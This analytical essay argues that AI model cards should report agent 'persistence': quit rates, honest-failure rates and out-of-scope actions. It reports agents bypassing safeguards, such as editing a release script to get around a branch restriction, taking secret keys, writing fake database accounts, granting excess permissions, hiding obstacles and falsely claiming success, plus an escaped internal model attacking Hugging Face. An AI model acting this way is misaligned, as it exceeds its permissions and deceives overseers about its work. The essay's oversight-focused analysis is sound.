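The table lists published findings that bear on persistence, but it is not exhaustive, so a card may include measures missing from its row. Anthropic's most recent entry before November comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz comments on two other Anthropic cards in *Claude Opus 5* and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October. According to the company's *frontier safety*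 page, such cards summarise results that it publishes in full in separate safety reports.

| Card | Published finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Failed 0.8% of a test for destructive action; Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% | *Reckless Agentic Behavior* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures, with a profile similar to Mythos Preview's | Anthropic |
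| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Roughly level with Opus 4.8 on alignment; "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Largest gains over Opus 4.8 include "long-horizon knowledge work" | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gains in "long-horizon professional work"; low assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | A section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public stores of shared code | Mowshowitz |
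| GPT-6 Astra | Worked around 19% of warnings ("unwanted persistence"); 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model (appendix) | 42 serious flags in 50,319 coding tasks | OpenAI |
| Dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra (appendix) | Worked around 15.0% to 17.2% of warnings, depending on the time budget | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests; more likely to omit known obstacles | Mowshowitz |
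| Gemini 4 Argon | A summary, with full results in Google's safety reports | Google DeepMind |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because each developer wrote its own tests. Figures can also differ between editions of the same card. In the first edition of one card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol retried or evaded a blocked command in 5% of runs. After OpenAI updated the test in September, the figure for the same model was 7.3%.

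### Budgets and effort in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI reports its main tests of restrictions and honesty at maximum reasoning effort. For ExploitGym, it plots the score against output tokens, with a cap on tokens but no time limit. On PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has one graphics processor and five hours, half the time the full benchmark allows, to improve a small language model. On MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, the agent can submit up to three solutions and see each one's score.

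Token counts can change how a score should be interpreted. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same when they used similar numbers of tokens, although GPT-6 Sol reached 66.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 79.1%. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol did better at similar token counts, but its best score was 22.1%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used substantially more tokens.

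The card doesn't explain why GPT-6 Sol used fewer tokens. The model may have needed fewer tokens for each step, or it may have been less persistent and given up sooner. A quit rate would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The token plots also differ from budget curves, which an evaluator draws by varying the limit. In the card's monitoring plots, and probably in its cyber plots, each point represents a reasoning-effort setting, and its position shows how many tokens the model used. A model that quits early therefore appears at a lower token count and can look efficient.

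The card's best evidence of useful persistence comes from a few trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and could not steer it away from dead ends. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their test build lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Up to 64 subagents shared the work. The trials show that Astra can keep working for more than a day, but the card doesn't report how many trials failed, so it is unclear how often Astra does this.

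### OpenAI's simulation of coding work

The card's broadest measure of conduct is a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra redid the final turn of coding tasks from OpenAI staff. OpenAI used tasks that involved at least one tool call and whose conversation and files it could restore. Both models worked in the production version of Codex. An AI model simulated the tools and could run code in a copy of the original workspace. A monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4.

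| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | none | none |

Most of the less serious flags concern things like overstated confidence or unsupported claims of success. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

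OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the card, mentions only that Astra received roughly half as many of the more serious flags as Sol. The full figures are more mixed, since in 1,000 similar tasks a user could expect Astra to receive fewer than one serious flag but about 136 minor ones.

OpenAI published four examples of Astra's serious flags. Two followed an obstacle. One of these was the case in which Astra wrote fake accounts into a database. In the other, a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, and Astra changed the release script to make an exception. The remaining two involved no obvious setback. In one, while investigating a fault, Astra took a service's secret key to read messages. In the other, it gave a recurring agent more permissions than the job needed.

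The card doesn't show how many of the other 30 flags followed a failed attempt. The simulation also can't show how a model's behavior changes over a long run, because each model produced only the last turn. Any earlier failures came from whichever model did the original work.

Astra had fewer flags than Sol in total, but one of the less serious categories, searching for credentials, was more common. An agent that lacks the access it needs would naturally look for credentials next, so this category may be the closest in the simulation to unwanted persistence. The card's text does not give a rate for these searches.

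Part of Astra's overall improvement may come from weaker detection. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's is less revealing than Sol's. Weaker detection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Astra also did better on tests that score the model's actions, such as the one with blocked commands.

The simulated tools were fairly realistic. When a judge model was asked which run in a pair was the original, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. GPT-6 Sol also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate comparison, receiving 42 serious flags against 66. If both models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time.

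These rates are for models running in OpenAI's production harness. OpenAI found that this harness could sharply reduce attacks outside the task on ExploitGym, so the rates may not apply to customers who use a different harness.

### Time budgets from four minutes to a year

On 29 September, OpenAI added the appendix on dots, agents that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message or Slack. The appendix refers to "dots' persistence" several times, mostly to describe how the agents stay active over long periods rather than how they continue after failures.

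OpenAI repeated several of its tests with simulated deadlines and gave Astra a tool to check the time and wait. The table shows how often Astra worked around a warning and how often its final answer didn't mention that its search tool was unavailable.

| Time budget | Worked around a warning | Didn't mention the broken search tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
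| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 15.0% | 2.5% |

OpenAI concludes that the time budget has no meaningful effect on unwanted persistence. That is a fair reading of these figures, but they are a weak test of whether repeated failure makes a model more likely to break rules. Simulated time can pass while the model waits, so a model with a budget of a year may not make more attempts than one with a budget of four minutes. The warnings test also starts just after the model has met the barrier, before it has failed repeatedly.

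OpenAI notes that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower rate may reflect reduced engagement rather than better behaviour. Without a record of how the runs ended, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The ExploitGym honeypot is a better test of behavior during a long struggle, because its tasks are very hard. Astra made no attempt on the decoy with a budget of either 30 minutes or a year. OpenAI's monitor flagged one run at four hours, but a manual review found this was a false alarm.

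In another test in the appendix, violations became more common as the work got longer. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in the same workspace, where the limits often changed between tasks without the user saying so explicitly. Monitors flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

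If every task carried the same independent risk, the seven-task result would imply a rate for twelve tasks of

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 14%.

The actual rate was higher than 14%, possibly because each new task adds information and limits that the agent has to keep apart. Seven tasks form 21 pairs that an agent could mix up, and twelve tasks form 66. If the risk grew with the number of pairs, the rate would be about 25%, which is higher than the actual rate. The card's text doesn't give the number of samples, and the difference from 14% could be partly due to chance.

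These violations came from confusing one task's limits with another's, which can happen even when every task goes well. They are good evidence that long sessions carry extra risk, but they don't show that failure causes that risk.

OpenAI also tested whether dots respond correctly when a user narrows or withdraws permission partway through a task. They did so in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission itself changed. Those 17 successes are encouraging but too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 16% in such cases.

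### Anthropic's tests for reckless action

Anthropic tests whether models cause damage while trying to do what the user asked. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes three of these tests from the Mythos Preview card. The failure rates in the comparison table come from the first, the destructive production eval, and fell about thirtyfold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

For the second, Anthropic had models continue transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. As in OpenAI's simulation, the model took over partway through a task. Anthropic used two versions of the text to be continued, and Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 with both. The third was a behavioural audit. Anthropic found several cases in which Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos did something destructive without disclosing it, but none for the final model.

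Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the worst behaviour of the earlier versions came from attempts to solve users' tasks by unwanted means rather than from hidden goals. This makes the tests relevant to escalation, although a model can also delete the wrong files on its first attempt, without escalating. A falling failure rate could mean that a model has become more careful or that it gives up sooner.

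For Mythos Preview, greater care is the more likely explanation, because the model kept working long enough to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. However, it still sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's ordinary cyber tasks.

Later cards don't show a steady improvement. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview, and in its next assessment rated Mythos 5 slightly behind it. These judgements cover overall alignment, so the rate of destructive actions may not have changed in the same way. However, Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July count.

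Over the same period, Anthropic's models became better at long tasks, first from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and then from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Longer tasks give a model more chances to act recklessly, so readers need to know how long the test runs were before they apply a failure rate to longer work.

OpenAI has comparable tests, set in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. An agent can complete every task safely and without breaking a rule. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm or took an unauthorised action in 18.8% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI added instructions on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Much of a model's apparent caution can therefore come from its prompt, at least for Sol.

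### When a figure is missing

A figure missing from a model card may be in another document. Google publishes its full results in safety reports, and Anthropic refers readers of the Opus 5.5 card to its August 2026 Risk Report for its assessment of misalignment. OpenAI publishes a summary of a longer internal report on its safeguards.

OpenAI also appears to have assessed something close to quitting without publishing the results. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it reportedly said the model had improved on "model laziness". It must have had at least an informal way of judging laziness to say this, but the GPT-6 Astra card gives no figure for it. OpenAI's records of the honeypot runs should also show which runs Astra ended by itself, so the company could probably calculate a quit rate from them.

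Google has made the most direct claim about useful persistence. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that staff had seen Carbon "run for days to persist through dead ends" on complex engineering work. This is persistence in the strict sense, since the model kept going after failures. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting a product, and his statement doesn't show how often Carbon worked for days without success.

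The same article lists ExploitGym scores of 54.8% for Carbon and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Persistence may have contributed to Carbon's lead, but to judge how much, readers would need to know each model's token limits and how its runs ended.

### What official rules require

European rules call for developers to test their models thoroughly and document how they did it, but they don't require a budget curve or a quit rate. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must keep a detailed description of their evaluation methods and results, including the metrics they used, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They don't have to publish it.

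The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers elicitation in more detail. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, for instance by adjusting the model's tools, its harness and the computing power it can use while working. The tests should match both what relevant attackers could get out of the model and the conditions the developer expects in ordinary use. Evaluators should also have enough computing power to run tests for long enough and to repeat them.

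A developer that sold a model for day-long tasks but stopped every test after ten minutes would have trouble meeting those terms. But a developer that ran long tests could meet them without reporting how often the model gave up. Under the code, signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

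California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law lets them decide how long the tests run and whether to disclose the test budgets.

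## Should model cards report persistence separately?

A separate persistence entry would be useful for any model that developers sell for long, unattended work, because a benchmark score doesn't show when the model stops or what it does when it is stuck. Developers could calculate several figures for the entry from runs they already record. The main weakness is that developers publish a card when they release a model, so a card would not have covered the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which was still unreleased.

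### The case for an entry

Several researchers have argued for parts of such an entry. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets, state the rules of the test and compare models at matched budgets. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also proposes plotting scores against budgets, and he wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use of computing power. Tommaso Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model can look safe in a limited test and become unsafe when an attacker runs it with more computing power.

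These proposals concern how much computing power a test allows. The researchers do not propose also publishing how often a model quits or what it does on impossible tasks; the argument for doing so is an inference from the evidence about persistence.

Two models with the same score can need different supervision. One that hands back unsolved work after ten minutes needs someone there to pick it up, while one that keeps trying all night needs a spending limit and a monitor. A user who knows that a model looks for other routes when stuck can also withhold passwords and internet access before starting a long job.

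A capped test can also miss a change between versions of a model. If further training makes the model more willing to continue, its score at a small budget may stay the same, because few runs reach the point where the older version would have quit. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one got better results. Quit rates for both would have helped to show whether persistence contributed to the improvement.

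Threat assessments also need a separate persistence figure, because a low score is little reassurance if the model failed mostly by quitting and an attacker can restart it.

### A proposed entry

The table shows what an entry could look like. The models, Larch 1 and its successor Larch 2, and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Larch 1 | Larch 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Standard coding harness, no restarts | Same | None |
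| Prompt | Agent may stop or ask for help; limit not stated | Same | None |
| Success within 1 million tokens | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Success within 10 million tokens | 34% | 44% | +10 points |
| Success within 50 million tokens | 35% | 52% | +17 points |
| Quit rate at 1 million tokens | 40% | 5% | −35 points |
| Quit rate at 10 million tokens | 80% | 15% | −65 points |
| Quit rate at 50 million tokens | 96% | 30% | −66 points |
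| Honest-failure rate on impossible tasks | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Out-of-scope actions per run | 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 times as many |
| Out-of-scope actions per 1,000 steps | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 times as many |

The success and quit rates come from 1,000 runs of each model on solvable tasks. At each budget, the quit rate is the share of unsolved runs that the model has ended by itself. Within 10 million tokens, for example, Larch 2 solves its task in 440 runs. Of the other 560, it has quit 84 (15%) and is still working on 476.

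The remaining rows come from 500 runs of each model on impossible tasks. A run counts as an honest failure if the agent accurately reports that it couldn't finish, or asks for help, without doing anything out of scope. The entry should also state how the other runs ended. Larch 2 used up its budget in 12% of its 500 runs, went out of scope in 6% and falsely claimed success in 4%. Larch 1's figures were 1%, 1% and 8%.

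Larch 2 therefore lies less often than Larch 1 but breaks rules more often. A single persistence score would hide this difference, so the entry has several rows.

### How a reader would use it

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let Larch 2 spend 50 million tokens on a task or 10 million. Over 1,000 tasks, the higher limit brings 80 more successes, but it requires continuing the 476 runs still going at 10 million tokens. At least 336 of those use the full 40 million extra tokens without succeeding, so each additional success takes between 168 million and 238 million tokens. At an invented price of 20 cents per million tokens, each one costs about $34 to $48. The higher limit makes sense only if a solved task is worth more than that.

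The company would not face this decision with Larch 1, which has nearly always solved the task or quit by then. It needs to enforce a limit with Larch 2, because 70% of the runs that remain unsolved continue until something stops them.

The company can also estimate how often the model will break a rule. If it runs 1,000 tasks a week and 2% of them are accidentally impossible, Larch 2 will go out of scope on about one of those 20 tasks each week, while Larch 1 would do so about once every five weeks. The actual rate depends on how closely the company's impossible tasks resemble the developer's, and the estimate leaves out rule-breaking on solvable tasks. The estimate is still enough to justify restricting Larch 2's access before giving it the same jobs.

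Reporting out-of-scope actions both per run and per 1,000 steps helps to explain the increase. Larch 2 takes 12 times as many of these actions per run as Larch 1, but its runs on impossible tasks are eight times as long (400 steps compared with 50), so most of the increase comes from longer runs. The rate per 1,000 steps also rose from 0.2 to 0.3, but this could be chance, because Larch 1 took only five out-of-scope actions in the whole test. Developers with enough data should also report separate rates for early and late steps, to show any escalation.

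Someone assessing threats would instead use the same entry to choose the next test, since neither model's score at 50 million tokens shows the most it can do. Larch 1 usually quits, so the evaluator should try it in a harness that restarts it. Larch 2 usually runs out of tokens, so the evaluator should raise the limit.

### What a budget curve leaves out

One objection is that a budget curve already contains this information, since a model that quits early will have a flat curve. But curves can also be flat for other reasons. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from a simple rule for each run i:

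Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

Here sᵢ is the run's final score and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The budget curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. A failed run has a final score of zero, so it adds zero to the curve at every budget, whether the model quit after one million tokens or worked through all 50 million.

A restart loop might help Larch 1 considerably, but it wouldn't help a model with the same curve if that model never gives up and can't solve the remaining tasks.

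McFadyen and colleagues reported separately how many runs ended in repetition and how many ran out of tokens. Readers could not have worked out these counts from the curves.

A lighter option is to publish only budget curves and trajectory lengths. For the Larch models, this would show much of the difference in persistence, because most of Larch 1's failed runs would be short. A short run can also mean that the harness crashed, but developers could distinguish the two cases by reporting why each run ended, which would take almost no extra work. Readers could then calculate the quit rate themselves.

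The lighter option, which reports only curves and lengths, would still miss what happens on impossible tasks. By those measures Larch 2 looks like a plain improvement, since it works longer and solves more. Users wouldn't learn that it goes out of scope in 6% of runs on tasks it can't complete. The lighter option is enough for a model that answers mathematics questions without access to anyone's systems, but an agent with passwords, internet access or permission to change files needs the full entry.

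### Harnesses, training, cost and attackers

Persistence depends on both the model and its harness, so a figure in a model card may not hold in another company's software, and it may also go out of date. In a forum discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one commenter points out that the most capable version of a model usually doesn't exist yet at release, partly because people later build better harnesses for it.

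This is a good reason to name the harness, but not to leave out the figure, because every other agent score in a card has the same limitation. Developers could test the model in their own product and again in a basic loop that restarts it. A large gap between the two results would give customers a reason to repeat the test in their own software, while a small one would suggest that the behaviour comes mainly from the model.

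Publishing a number also gives developers a reason to train for it. If customers wanted a low quit rate, a developer could train a model never to stop, but its honest-failure rate on impossible tasks would drop. Reporting both figures makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the other. A developer could still train on tasks much like those in the test, so outside evaluators should keep some tasks secret.

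*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a related problem: scores on safety benchmarks can rise with general capability, which obscures whether safety itself has improved. A more skilled model leaves fewer and harder tasks unsolved, which could change its quit rate even if its willingness to continue stayed the same. Comparing two models' quit rates only on tasks that both failed would reduce this problem.

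Training a model to do well on a measure can also do some good. OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model behaved more safely in use. The company doesn't say by how much, but one would hope for this result if the tests resemble real work.

Cost is a more practical obstacle. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are squeezing evaluators, and that some get far less time with models before release than they used to. Reporting quit rates would add little to this burden, because developers can count quits in existing runs. The impossible tasks would require new runs. AISI's long cyber runs cost $10 each on average, and at that price 500 new runs would cost about $5,000.

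Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Evaluators can run hundreds of agents at once, but a two-day run still takes two days. Someone also has to confirm that each impossible task has no permitted solution. A developer with only a week before release could publish results for the smaller budgets first and add those for the largest later, provided it states in the card that the test is unfinished.

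Publishing the figures could also help attackers choose the most persistent model, but it would save them only a little work, because anyone with access to a public model can give it a few hard tasks and see when it stops. The entry wouldn't describe how the model got past any barrier, either. The argument for secrecy is stronger for models that only a few trusted customers can use. Developers of those models could give the exact cyber figures to a government evaluator and publish a range.

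### Models without a public card

Even a perfect public model card entry on persistence would not have warned anyone before the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was internal. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", so the company may have intended to release it eventually, but any card would have come after the attack.

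Public model cards may also cover less of the frontier in future. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

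Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to grow. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, interfaces and legal work, which slow a company that mainly wants the model for its own research. This is a forecast about incentives, and revenue from customers gives companies a reason to release their models. But if he is right, the most persistent models could be in use for much of their lifetime without a model card.

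The obvious remedy is to complete the same entry for the internal model before staff give it long unattended work. This could have shown how the model behind the attack behaved on impossible tasks before OpenAI ran it on a benchmark that contained many of them. But the information alone might not have been enough, since OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and did not stop the run. An internal report therefore needs a rule attached, for example that no model with an honest-failure rate below a set level may run overnight without a monitor that can stop it.

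OpenAI has already published something close to a report on an unreleased model. In its July account of the long-running model, OpenAI acknowledged that existing evaluations had missed the model's failures. But the account gave no rates, and Transformer calculates that it appeared at least ten weeks after the model posted its results on GitHub.

Outside evaluators have also begun to examine internal models. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model. METR assessed the risk at each company rather than reporting on each model, which suits systems that may change every few weeks. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't keep them running against a serious effort to shut them down.

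METR says three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack. Redwood Research adds that the company gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Such investigations explain failures that have already happened, whereas a persistence entry in a model card would be most useful before they occur.

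OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, one of which covers internal deployment. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

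Apollo's task is to find out whether models secretly work against their developers, not how long they keep trying. But an outsider would need the same access to unreleased models and training checkpoints to fill in a persistence entry. OpenAI could also supply some of the figures from ordinary use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, so it could count the out-of-scope actions its monitor catches per thousand steps of real work.

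The largest AI developers could already include persistence figures in the risk assessments they file under California's SB 53, though the public wouldn't see them. The law requires these developers to send the state's emergency services office an assessment of the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Transformer points out that the law sets no minimum content for these assessments, and that legislators dropped a requirement to publish them after companies objected. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but only of whether a company follows its own safety plan.

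Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants stronger rules, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he puts risk assessments first among five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that companies would have to complete these assessments before training an advanced model or using it internally. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun such assessments. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait between finishing a model's training and using the model in research on its successors. Two weeks is long enough for many runs of a day or two, so evaluators could measure persistence during the wait.

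Patel would go further and require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. He argues that if a company's controls are too weak for the public, they are also too weak for that work. Public model cards would cover more models under his rule. But neither his rule nor the 14-day wait would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking a cyber test, not building a new model. Any requirement to measure persistence first should therefore also cover long evaluations, and the earliest measurements should come from short, closely watched runs.

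Companies could still make these reports look better than they should. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independently audited risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify them so that a determined company couldn't game them. Fixed counts are harder to water down than a general statement that risks are low, but a company can still pick easy tasks, so an auditor should choose at least some of the tasks and check a sample of the trajectories.

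A reasonable arrangement would be a confidential report before extended internal use and a public summary within a fixed period. The summary could give the model's quit rate, honest-failure rate and out-of-scope actions without its name or technical details. Neither a confidential report nor a summary published months later would have helped Hugging Face protect itself. For companies in its position, the benefit depends on whether the developer restricts the model after reading the results.
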